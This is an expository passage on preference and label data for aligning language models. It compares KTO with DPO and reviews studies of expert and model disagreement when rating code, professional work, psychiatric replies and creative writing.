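A developer who only wants the policy to avoid bad outputs may not need preference pairs. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains the policy on single outputs, each marked good or bad. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point.

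KTO uses DPO's implied reward without the factor β. This reward, r, is positive if training has made the output more likely. DPO compares the rewards of two outputs. KTO compares one output's reward with a reference point z₀, which estimates how far the policy as a whole has moved from the starting model. Each output then has the value

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

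and training maximises the average value. The weights λ_D and λ_U set the importance of good and bad examples, and β controls how quickly the value levels off.

If A, B and C are marked good and D is marked bad, training pushes the rewards of A, B and C above the reference point, z₀, and D's reward below it. No label favours A over B. A crude change that raises a good example's reward also moves the policy away from the starting model, which raises z₀ and cancels the gain, so the policy has to learn what distinguishes good outputs from bad ones.

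In KTO, an example affects training most when its reward is near z₀, and hardly at all when its reward is very high or very low. If someone mistakenly marks D good after training has made D very unlikely, the label does little damage. But an unusual correct solution may also have almost no effect.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and it matched or beat DPO. They used the same preference data for both methods, but for KTO they labelled the winner of each pair good and the loser bad. In one comparison, a model solved 53.5% of mathematics problems after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. The difference on programming problems was negligible, with 30.9% solved after KTO and 30.1% after DPO.

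KTO also works well with unequal numbers of good and bad examples. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO on only 10% of the good examples, with λ_D increased to compensate, still did better than one trained with DPO. This is useful for hard programming tasks, where most attempts fail. *SLIME* (2026) still presents KTO's tolerance of unequal numbers as one of its strengths, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the method to diffusion language models.

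Turning preferences into good and bad labels is risky when both outputs are acceptable. If an expert prefers A to B, the conversion labels B as bad, and training then pushes the policy away from a correct program. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the assumption behind this conversion naive. Ratings are easier to convert, but the result depends on the threshold. If ratings of 3 and above count as good, Expert 1's ratings make A, B and C good examples, but raising the threshold to 4 makes C a bad one.

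Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when outputs are already labelled good or bad, especially if one label is rare. For preference data, they expect DPO to work better if the labels contain little noise and few contradictions, and KTO otherwise. Good and bad labels are probably enough for code if the developer has no preference among correct programs and the grader checks every requirement. METR's maintainers rejected some patches that had passed the tests, so those tests did not check every requirement. If the test results were the labels, KTO would train the policy to write more patches like the rejected ones. A developer who wants the policy to favour A over C needs a label that records the difference.

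## Ranking several acceptable solutions, with code as the test case

An expert may struggle to choose between two acceptable programs for any of four reasons, and a forced choice does not record which one applies. The expert may notice no difference, or may notice one and judge the programs equally good. The programs may be incomparable, with each better in some respect and neither better overall. Or the prompt may leave out a fact that would settle which program is better.

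Code is useful for studying these cases because tests can first establish that several programs work. Any remaining disagreement among experts is then mostly about preference.

### Four situations behind one label

The three working solutions to the duplicate-removal task can illustrate all four.

| Situation | Example | What would settle the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | A, B and C, when the expert sees only their results on a short list | Seeing the code, or results on harder inputs |
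| Equally good | A and B, for an expert who cares only how running time grows with the list | Any improvement the expert notices |
| Incomparable | A and B, for an expert who values both explicit and short code | A large improvement to one of them |
| Dependent on unstated context | A and C, when the prompt does not say what the list contains | The missing fact |

An expert who sees only that all three solutions return the same result has no basis for ranking them. The label will reflect chance or a habit, such as clicking the solution on the left.

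An expert can see from the code that A and B are different programs. If the expert cares only about how running time grows, they are still equally good, because doubling the list roughly doubles the time for both. Most programmers care about other qualities too, and one who values both A's explicit steps and B's brevity may have no way to weigh one against the other.

The choice between A and C is different again, because most experts would have a firm opinion if they knew what the list contained. C is the only acceptable solution of the three if the items cannot be hashed, but it is far too slow if the list holds 100,000 distinct numbers. Suppose that seven of ten experts imagine long lists of numbers and three imagine nested lists. They will produce seven labels for A and three for C. This split comes from different guesses about the prompt rather than different tastes in code, and all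 ten would agree if they were told what the list contained.

A tie option would help when programs are indistinguishable or equally good. It works poorly for incomparable programs, and it is wrong for A and C, which are never equally good on the lists that matter. An expert comparing A and C needs a way to write "C if the items may be lists, otherwise A".

### Telling incomparable from equally good

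Philosophers of value test for this with the small-improvement argument, which Joseph Raz uses in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and Ruth Chang develops in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002).

Suppose an expert thinks that neither A nor B is better. Renaming the variable `out` in A to `unique` makes the code a little clearer, so the expert prefers the new version, A+, to A. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, so the expert should prefer A+ to B. But a programmer torn between explicit and concise code is unlikely to change their mind over one variable name. If A+ is better than A but not better than B, then A and B were not equally good.

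Raz takes this pattern to show that the options are incommensurable. Chang agrees that it rules out "better", "worse" and "equal", but argues that the options may still be comparable through a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Which of them is right matters little for labelling, because both deny that the two programs deserve the same score.

The usual reply is that the expert is uncertain. Either one program is better or they are equal, and the expert cannot tell which. Suppose the expert's best estimate is that A and B are equally good, with a standard error of 10 points on a quality scale, and the new variable name makes A+ 1 point better than A. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that A+ is better than B is only 54%. A sensible expert would still decline to rank A+ and B, even if the programs are comparable.

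Chang's answer relies on cases where uncertainty seems out of place, such as whether a cup of coffee or a cup of tea tastes better to you when you have just tasted both. Uncertainty is harder to rule out with code. An expert can know exactly what A and B do and still not know how often a future colleague will misread B, which is a factual question that somebody could study. A practical check is to give the expert the missing information, such as timings or the experience of the team that will maintain the code. If the expert then prefers one, the problem was uncertainty. If they remain torn, incomparability becomes more plausible, though not proven.

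The Bradley-Terry model fits these labels poorly on either view. Suppose experts split evenly on A and B, 90% prefer A+ to A, and 55% prefer A+ to B. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the best-fitting rewards are 0 for A, 0.51 for B and 1.24 for A+.

| Pair | Experts who prefer the first | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | 90% | 78% |
| A+ and B | 55% | 67% |
| B and A | 50% | 62% |

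The fitted model ranks B above A, although the experts were evenly split between them. A gets a low reward because it usually loses to A+, an improved copy of it, while B did almost as well as A+ when the two were compared. Uncertain experts could produce the same labels, since A is easy to compare with A+ but both are hard to compare with B. The formula can only represent a hard comparison as a small difference in quality.

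### What 73 experts preferred

Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) provide the largest body of direct evidence on code in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*. They collected about 3,000 pairs of Python programs that address the same problem but differ along one of four axes. A survey of 25 professional programmers had confirmed that the axes matter in practice and that the right choice depends partly on the project.

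For commenting and modularity, the researchers had a language model, CodeGemma-7B, rewrite existing programs with more comments or more functions, then reviewed the results by hand. For complexity and readability, they used pairs written by people.

The 73 experts each had a computer science degree and a background in software engineering. They had also passed, without mistakes, a test that asked them, for example, to identify the more heavily commented program in a pair. Three experts rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first program) to 5 (strongly prefer the second). The scale had no midpoint, so they had to choose one program and indicate how strongly they preferred it.

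The researchers measured disagreement as the average distance between two experts' ratings of the same pair of programs. In one example, both programs compute Fibonacci numbers, but one has few comments and the other has a comment on almost every step. Three experts rated this pair 5, 1 and 1. The distances between their ratings are 4, 4 and 0, so the disagreement is 2.67 points.

| Axis | How the two programs differ | Pairs | Mean disagreement |
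|---|---|---|---|
| Commenting | Share of lines that are comments | 765 | 1.93 |
| Modularity | Number of functions and modules per line | 706 | 1.81 |
| Complexity | Growth of running time and memory with the input | 1,030 | 1.67 |
| Readability | A score built from features such as line length and loops | 442 | 1.49 |
| All | | about 2,940 | 1.74 |

Mokhova and colleagues deliberately avoid the usual agreement statistics, on the grounds that subjective preferences have no right answer to agree on. A rough benchmark is still useful. If two people picked points on an n-point scale independently, with every point equally likely, the expected distance between them would be

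$$\frac{n^2-1}{3n} = \frac{35}{18} \approx 1.94 \quad \text{for } n = 6$$

The experts' overall disagreement was about 90% of what random ratings would produce, and their disagreement on commenting was 99% of that level. The study does not include this calculation.

The benchmark is seriously limited because it assumes that experts use all six points equally, which real experts do not. If they chose at random among only the middle four, the expected distance would be 1.25, and 1.74 would be worse than chance. If they chose at random between the two ends, it would be 2.5, and even the figure for commenting would show some agreement. Distance also ignores which program an expert favours. Ratings of 2 and 3 are one point apart but favour different programs, while 3 and 5 are two points apart and favour the same one. The figures therefore support the claim that experts share little taste in comments,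 but they are too imprecise to show how little.

The figure for readability may be lower partly because the researchers kept pairs in which the more readable program was also the less complex one, which left less of a trade-off to disagree about.

Haste may explain some of the disagreement. In a pilot, experts rated about 90 pairs an hour, which left about 40 seconds to read each problem and two programs. Some pairs also did not offer two acceptable solutions. One problem required dynamic programming (a method that stores partial results for reuse) to find the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag, and the code had to return both the value and the items. One program returned the items but tried every combination. The other used dynamic programming but, according to a comment by one of the language models in the study, returned only the value. The experts rated this pair 3, 2 and 1,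 and some of them may have been judging which unmet requirement mattered less.

Indistinguishable programs can explain little of the disagreement, because the labelling tool stated how the programs differed, for example that one "uses minimal commenting". The other three situations are hard to separate. The tool described no project, although the surveyed programmers had said that the project matters, so experts had to imagine one. The small-improvement test is not possible because nobody rated improved versions of the programs. The researchers asked 26 experts to explain their slight preferences, and those explanations are probably the best evidence for telling the situations apart.

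### How language models rated the same pairs

Developers increasingly use language models to produce preference labels, so it matters whether a model's ratings resemble those of experts. Mokhova and colleagues had five models rate all the pairs on the same scale and compared their ratings with the experts' using two measures. The first is the average distance between a model's rating and the mean of the three experts' ratings. The second, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares how often the model and the experts used each point on the scale, and is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

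| Model | Distance from the experts' mean | Divergence from the experts' distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.25 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.49 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.85 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-16B | 1.89 | 0.72 |

Most of the models chose the ends of the scale far more often than the experts did. The exception, GPT-5 mini, spread its ratings much as the experts did, but its ratings of individual pairs were among the furthest from theirs. A developer who compared only the overall distributions would have picked one of the worst models for labelling individual pairs.

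The distances in this table are not comparable with the 1.74 between experts, because an average of several ratings tends to lie in the middle. For example, the experts rated the Fibonacci pair 5, 1 and 1, which gives a mean of 2.33. GPT-5 mini rated it 3, only 0.67 from the mean, although no expert gave a rating near 3. When experts disagree about a pair, a model can therefore score well with a middle rating that is not close to any of theirs.

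The models were also inconsistent with themselves. In a separate experiment, 13 models chose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and then between two programs that matched the descriptions. GPT-5 mini's two choices agreed only 25% of the time, well below the 50% that coin flips would give. Qwen3-8B's choices agreed 90% of the time, but it was choosing by position, since its choice changed every time the researchers swapped the order of the options.

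The researchers then examined 20 pairs on which GPT-5 mini and at least one expert disagreed, and found that both sometimes relied on unstated assumptions. In one pair, the programs computed the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The first used repeated subtraction, which is simple but slow for large numbers. The second was faster but also calculated coefficients that nobody had asked for. GPT-5 mini strongly preferred the first "for typical small-to-moderate integers". An expert slightly preferred the second because the first would be slow on a large input. The two preferences were based on different input sizes, much like those of the experts who imagine different lists when they compare A with C.

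### What changes when people can run the code

It is hard to tell how a program behaves by reading its code. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website that runs the code before anyone votes. A user enters a request, two anonymous models write programs, and the user can try and edit both before choosing between them. In one example, both models' code for a photo gallery looked reasonable as text, but only one produced a good page. The site shows the two results at the same time so that users do not favour whichever model finishes first.

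Over five months, the site collected more than 14,000 conversations with ten models. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations in which the user had made at least two requests and run the code.

They did not ask people to vote both with and without running the programs, so their evidence on the effect of running them is indirect. They had 15 language models predict the users' votes, first from the code alone and then with logs and screenshots as well. Thirteen of the 15 became more accurate. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rose from 58.7% to 66.2% overall and from 56.4% to 76.5% on diagrams, where appearance matters most. But InternVL3-78B fell from 57.3% to 46.8%, so the extra material can also make a model less accurate. Models would be expected to predict votes better when given the information the voters had. The result shows that users relied on what they saw on the screen, but it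 does not show that their votes were more correct.

The researchers also checked the votes by having two programmers with more than five years of experience repeat 470 of the comparisons. The programmers ran every program and had up to ten minutes for each comparison. They agreed with the original votes 80% and 86% of the time, and with each other 83% of the time (a kappa of 0.67).

This agreement is much better than the near-random agreement on commented and uncommented code. The statistics differ, so the two results can't be compared directly, but much of the gap probably comes from pairs in which one program fails or misses part of the request. The remaining disagreements fit this explanation, since Zhuo and colleagues attribute them mainly to the interactive nature of the task. Often both programs ran successfully but handled inputs, error messages or the user's next step differently,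 and experts who tried different things preferred different programs.

Running code therefore makes some hard comparisons easy, but only if someone tries an input that reveals a difference, such as a very long or a nested list for A, B and C. Running the code doesn't show whether a colleague will understand B next year. Users of the site usually tested only briefly, and 72% of the recorded sessions with a program's interface lasted 30 seconds or less.

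BigCodeArena gives users who favour neither program two options, "Tie" and "Both Bad", which mean nearly opposite things to a developer who wants to know which programs are acceptable. But the site's ranking of models counts either vote as half a win for each side, and the benchmark for automatic judges merges the two into one category, so some information about acceptability is lost. Even a "Tie" vote is ambiguous, because it may only mean that the task was too easy for either model to fail.

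### A separate preference set for each criterion

Developers can ask which program is faster, shorter or safer instead of which is better overall. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, built six preference sets this way. They started with competition problems and human-written solutions, added solutions from three language models, and kept about 120,000 that passed all the tests.

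| Set | Preferred program | Rejected program | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Best test results among programs that compile | Worst test results among programs that compile | 3,868 |
| Security | No known vulnerability | The same program with a vulnerability added | 3,145 |
| Efficiency | Fewest processor instructions | Most processor instructions | 3,358 |
| Conciseness | Shortest | Longest | 3,349 |

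The other two sets favour programs without "code smells" (signs of poor structure that a checking tool can detect) and programs with fewer possible paths through them. Despite the study's title, software produced all the labels, with no human judgements. The labels in each set are consistent because they follow a single rule, but experts may not want that rule. For example, the conciseness set assumes that people prefer shorter code, but comments make a program longer, and experts disagree widely about comments.

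The sets can rank the same two programs in opposite orders. C is shorter than A, so a conciseness label would favour C. On long lists A needs far fewer instructions, so an efficiency label would favour A. Neither label is wrong, and anyone who knows which set each came from can see why they differ. If a developer merged the sets without recording where each label came from, the two labels would look like a disagreement between annotators.

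Yin and colleagues trained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on one set at a time. They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses only the preferred programs, with DPO and with SFT followed by DPO. The results for their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were as follows.

| Measure | Before training | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved in at least one of five attempts | 20.8% | 27.0% | 25.4% | 25.8% |
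| Answers judged secure | 70.2% | 86.8% | 71.9% | 86.4% |
| Correct solutions faster than a reference solution | 80.8% | 84.5% | 78.0% | 85.9% |
| Correct solutions shorter than a reference solution | 43.3% | 94.9% | 49.7% | 97.7% |

The researchers conclude that SFT is enough when someone can verify that a solution is optimal, as with correctness. When a better solution may always exist, as with efficiency, they recommend adding DPO so that the model can improve on its examples. The evidence for the first conclusion is fairly good, but the differences supporting the second are small. With 500 test problems, one percentage point is only five problems. In the set that rewards fewer paths, SFT alone produced more solutions that were both correct and simple for five of the six models.

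Yin and colleagues' explanation of why DPO can do harm is useful for acceptable outputs in general. DPO compares the two outputs in a pair and ignores all others. In their example, a policy begins by writing output A 30% of the time, B 20% and C 50%, and the only label prefers A to B. A policy that writes A 20% of the time, B never and C 80% satisfies that label perfectly, even though A, the preferred output, has become rarer and C, which nobody evaluated, has become more common.

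### The criterion behind an overall label

Even when a dataset is meant to isolate one criterion, experts may judge by another. One pair of programs in the study by Mokhova and colleagues was supposed to test complexity. Both programs looked for the longest common subsequence of two strings, meaning the longest series of characters that appears in both in the same order. One was fast, and the other was too slow to use on any but very short strings. One expert slightly preferred the slow program because its comments were "much more precise". Another slightly preferred the fast one but complained that it lacked comments. Without the written explanations, the two labels would look like a slight disagreement about speed.

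Identical labels can also hide different criteria. Two experts may both prefer A to C, one because A is faster and the other because the name `seen` makes the logic easier to follow. They will disagree when the faster program in a pair is harder to read.

A reward model must infer the expert's reasons from the programs themselves. Suppose an expert prefers A to B because A is more explicit, and A to C because A is faster on long lists. A is also the longest of the three programs. A reward model that gave longer programs higher rewards would reproduce both labels, but it would also favour padded code that is neither explicit nor fast. More such labels would help only if the expert preferred the shorter program in some of them.

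Separate labels would expose the mistake. On speed, the expert would rate A and B as roughly equal and both as better than C. Length cannot explain that pattern, because B is the shortest of the three. BigCodeArena similarly offers optional votes on correctness, efficiency, explainability, maintainability and interface design.

The extra votes take time and do not produce an overall ranking by themselves. Someone still has to decide how much speed to give up for a line of explanation. If the experts apply different weights, or change them from one pair to the next, their overall choices can conflict or even form cycles. For A and C, the weights depend mostly on the lists the program will receive, which the developer may be able to find out. For A and B, they depend on who will read the code, and two teams could reasonably choose different weights.

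## How far experts agree, and why they differ

Two experts may label the same pair in opposite ways because one of them made a mistake, because the task left something open, or because they hold different professional standards. A developer can't tell these cases apart from the labels alone, and needs further evidence to decide whether to correct a label, complete the instructions or respect a difference of opinion. The duplicate-removal solutions show what evidence would help.

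| | Error | Open task | Different standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | An expert prefers D to A, having missed that D loses the order | Experts compare A and C while imagining different lists | One expert wants explicit code and picks A, another wants short code and picks B |
| The same expert labels the pair again | The answer often changes | The answer changes if the expert imagines a different list | The answer stays the same |
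| The expert's labels on other pairs | No pattern | A pattern only where the same fact is missing | A consistent lean towards one quality |
| Someone supplies the missing fact | Little effect | Experts converge | Experts still differ |
| An interviewer asks for reasons | The expert withdraws the label | The expert names an assumption | The expert defends a principle |

None of these tests is conclusive alone. An expert who misreads the instructions may repeat the mistake on every pair, which looks like a settled standard. An expert who is torn between A and B may switch from one day to the next without making any mistake. People can also justify almost any choice afterwards, so an interview is most convincing when it explains a pattern already present in the labels.

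### Professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, measured expert agreement across 44 occupations. Professionals wrote tasks from their own work and completed them, and AI models did the same tasks. Other experts in the same occupation compared the resulting files, such as spreadsheets and slide decks, without being told who or what had made them, though some could probably guess because the models had recognisable styles. A comparison took over an hour on average.

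Two experts who graded the same output agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

It is hard to infer the cause of the disagreement from the 71%. Suppose every comparison had one right answer and each expert independently missed it with probability e. Ignoring ties, two experts would agree with probability

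$$(1-e)^2 + e^2$$

which is 0.71 when e is about 0.18. Errors alone could explain the result only if experts who had spent an hour on a comparison still got almost one in five wrong. But suppose instead that experts never made errors, agreed on all the clear pairs and split evenly on the rest. Then 58% of the pairs would have to be contested to produce the same 71%. The truth is probably a mixture. Missing information is unlikely to be the main cause, since experts rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. They did judge structure, style and formatting as well as correctness, which leaves plenty of room for different standards.

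Agreement was higher for weaker models, and chance explains part of that. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's only 12.5% of the time. Two graders who each picked GPT-4o at random 12.5% of the time, and the professional otherwise, would agree 78% of the time. The automated grader did worse on the work of OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own outputs.

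Losing a comparison is weak evidence that an output is unacceptable. In a follow-up, other experts rated how bad GPT-5's work was on tasks where it had lost to the professional. Roughly half of their ratings were "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% were "bad" or "catastrophic". In the other 23%, the new expert disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's work. The answer options revealed that an earlier expert had preferred the human's work, which may have discouraged some experts from disagreeing.

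### Three psychiatrists

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence on why experts differ, because it combined ratings with interviews. The researchers wrote fictional messages from people with symptoms such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or compulsions, and collected 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practising on examples. Each then rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

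| Factor | What the psychiatrists rated | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | Clarity about the limits of an AI | 0.09 |
| Likelihood of harm | The chance that someone acts on harmful content | 0.16 |
| Severity of harm | How serious the harm could be | 0.19 |
| Correctness | Fit with clinical evidence | 0.20 |
| Empathy and validation | Warmth and absence of stigma | 0.20 |
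| Relevance | Fit with the user's message | 0.26 |
| Actionability and encouragement | Practical next steps and hope | 0.27 |
| Active listening | Depth of reflection on what the user wrote | 0.30 |

By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor.

Jafari and colleagues also measured how far, on average, the three ratings of a reply lay from their mean. Disagreement was widest on some of the most dangerous subjects. The average distance was 0.60 points both for replies at risk of supporting suicidal thoughts and for those that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.57 for self-harm, and 0.46 for replies about ADHD. For scale, ratings of 5, 4 and 3 have an average distance of 0.67, and ratings of 4, 4 and 3 have one of 0.44. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but not large.

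The disagreement had a direction. Psychiatrist A gave a higher rating than Psychiatrist C in 52% of cases and a lower one in only 15%. In the interviews, the three described different clinical outlooks:

- Psychiatrist A put safety first. A reply that avoided harm generally passed, even if it did little to help, and A's ratings averaged 4.19.
- Psychiatrist B cared most about engagement. A safe but cold reply was a failure if it made the person close the chat, and B's ratings averaged 3.76.
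- Psychiatrist C emphasised culture and circumstances. A reply that suited one community could be wrong for another, and C's ratings averaged 3.64.

The interviews explain the ratings on boundaries well. C gave a high rating only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, and C gave 92% of all replies a 2. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. A's average rating was 1.69 points higher than C's, and the gap was too steady to come from carelessness.

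The task also left some things unspecified. B pointed out that raters have to imagine who will receive the reply, and that two raters may imagine different people. Jafari and colleagues argue that more calibration would not remove the disagreement, because it would require an expert to give up a clinical philosophy. That seems right about the experts' opinions but less so about their labels. An instruction on whether the AI must identify itself as an AI in its reply would probably have brought A's and C's ratings of boundaries much closer together.

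The low correlations don't necessarily mean that the psychiatrists would give conflicting preference labels. The version of the intraclass correlation used in this study drops when one rater is stricter than another, even if both rank the replies in the same order. If A rated three replies 5, 4 and 3 and C rated them 3, 2 and 1, the correlation would be only 0.33, although they would agree on every pairwise choice. C's ratings on boundaries would usually produce no preference, because two randomly chosen replies would both have a 2 about 85% of the time. The study is therefore strong evidence that the psychiatrists used the rating scale differently, but weaker evidence that they would choose different replies in a direct comparison.

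Annotators can agree more when they choose directly between two outputs than when they rate each one separately. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), panels of five annotators judged the same 612 pairs of images both ways. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.37 for direct choices and 0.31 for choices derived from the ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no such advantage for direct choices with text.

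The harm ratings are harder to interpret because the rubric makes 5 the best score on every factor, but the analysis treats a high harm score as more harm. C's averages on the two harm factors were above 4.7, which would mean C found the replies almost harmless under the rubric but very harmful under the analysis.

The study's main limitation is that it had only three raters. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so the outlook's effect cannot be separated from that person's habits, and a different third psychiatrist could have raised or lowered every correlation. Jafari and colleagues also chose the three for their different specialties and theoretical orientations, which made wide disagreement more likely. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so the study did not measure how consistent each was. Jafari and colleagues present the result as an existence proof and call for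 other panels to repeat the study.

### Causes of disagreement in two preference datasets

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in the outputs themselves. They obtained the individual annotators' labels for two datasets of general requests, many from real users. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs and could declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each answer separately, and Zhang and colleagues derived preferences from the differences between the ratings.

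A pair counted as contested if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contested pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with a strong preference on each side | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

MultiPref has more contested pairs but fewer that sharply divide annotators. The different formats may explain some of this, so the figures do not show that one group of annotators was more careful.

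Zhang and colleagues then read samples of contested pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A single pair could fall into several categories, so the shares add up to about 160%.

| Cause | What differs between the two answers | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Each answers a different valid reading of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | Amount of detail or number of examples | 38% | 44% |
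| Format | Use of lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Creative style | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Level of knowledge assumed in the reader | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety | Whether or how to decline a risky request | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | Whether to attempt the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying against refusing | One answers and the other declines | 5% | 4% |
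| Refusing in different ways | Both decline, with different wording or reasons | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | False statements or broken text | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and programmers disagreed most about a similar feature, the number of comments. Underspecified tasks account for about a fifth of contested pairs, and these are the ones that better prompts could fix.

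Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes, but their method only partly supports this. The "errors" category covers mistakes in the answers, which some annotators notice and others miss or forgive. Misclicks and careless reading by annotators can't be detected from the text, so the taxonomy has no category for them. The researchers also categorized only pairs on which annotators disagreed. Many pairs on which annotators agreed must also differ in length, and without a comparison of the two groups, it is unclear how often length caused the disagreement and how often it was merely present.

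Sorting pairs into these categories requires judgement. When three of the researchers sorted 50 further pairs from each dataset, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6. The frequencies are therefore best read as a rough ordering, but the taxonomy shows that reasonable annotators could disagree about most of the contested pairs.

### Answers that may not be preferences

Some annotators may have no preference to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check for this possibility before they decide how to combine labels. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, which found that when people were asked the same political question months apart, their two answers were often nearly unrelated. Survey researchers use the term non-attitudes for answers from people who had no opinion but responded anyway, out of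 politeness or to avoid seeming ignorant.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. A programmer who has never thought about dictionary order might choose A one day because they notice the loop, and B another day because they notice the single line. Each choice reflects a real consideration, but the preference is unstable. The other two categories are measurement artefacts, such as answers from someone who misunderstood the task, and genuine preferences, which should stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded.

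Their evidence comes from two datasets of ratings on scales that run to 100. Neither dataset relied on experts. In PRISM, some people rated the same exchange more than once. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful a request was. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

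These examples show that some answers are unstable, but not how common non-attitudes are. All 44 cases involve inconsistent ratings, and the researchers inferred the cause of the inconsistency from the content. They classed a changing score for a greeting as a non-attitude because they could see no plausible reason to prefer one greeting to another.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms flips the majority judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. More consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the filter shifts labels towards "harmful" as well as removing noise.

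The 18.6% figure warrants caution. The detailed results come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt. Compared with drawing from all annotators, restricting the draw to the more consistent half flipped the majority label for 17 prompts, and restricting it to the less consistent half flipped it for 11. The 18.6% may combine these two counts. Close decisions can also flip by chance in small panels, and the analysis does not compare these flips with those from randomly chosen halves.

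The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem. It divides the variance of a person's ratings within one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings, and does not use repeated ratings. Someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones within a theme will have a high variance and may count as inconsistent. Removing such people could make the labels worse. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

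Their practical proposal is sounder than that result. They suggest showing each annotator 5 to 8% of items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. For ordinary annotation at 50 cents a label, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Expert labels cost far more. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a GDPval task for the first time, so 20 repeats at that speed would take each expert about 36 hours. The time and expense may explain why repeat labels from experts are scarce.

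### Experts compared with other annotators

Developers pay for experts partly because experts catch errors that others miss. A physician should notice a wrong dose, and a programmer should notice that C will be slow on a long list. This should reduce disagreements that arise because only some annotators spot a mistake. But experts can still disagree about answers that contain no mistakes, and the evidence is mixed on whether they do so less than other people.

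The strongest evidence that experts agree with each other more than general readers do comes from creative writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers, nearly all from leading US creative writing programmes, with 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups read pairs of short excerpts in the style of a well-known author, one by a trained writer and one by an AI model, and had to choose the better one. When the models were given a prompt with examples, agreement on writing quality, measured by kappa, was 0.41 among the experts and 0.08 among the general readers.

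The two groups also favoured opposite sides, with general readers leaning towards the AI excerpts and experts towards the human ones. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports that the majority of three experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of cases. The judges' written reasons help to explain the difference. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and how easy a text was to follow, while experts discussed narrative voice, imagery, sentence structure and the characters' inner lives. Someone who wanted to sell more books could reasonably choose different annotators from someone who wanted to train better novelists.

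After the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's books, experts preferred its excerpts to the human ones for quality 58% of the time, so they were not simply loyal to human writing. General readers preferred the model's excerpts 70% of the time. Agreement among experts rose to a kappa of 0.67, while agreement among general readers reached only 0.12.

In the MultiPref dataset, two experts and two ordinary annotators labelled each pair of responses. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as having a graduate degree in the relevant field. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs, counting a tie as a separate label.

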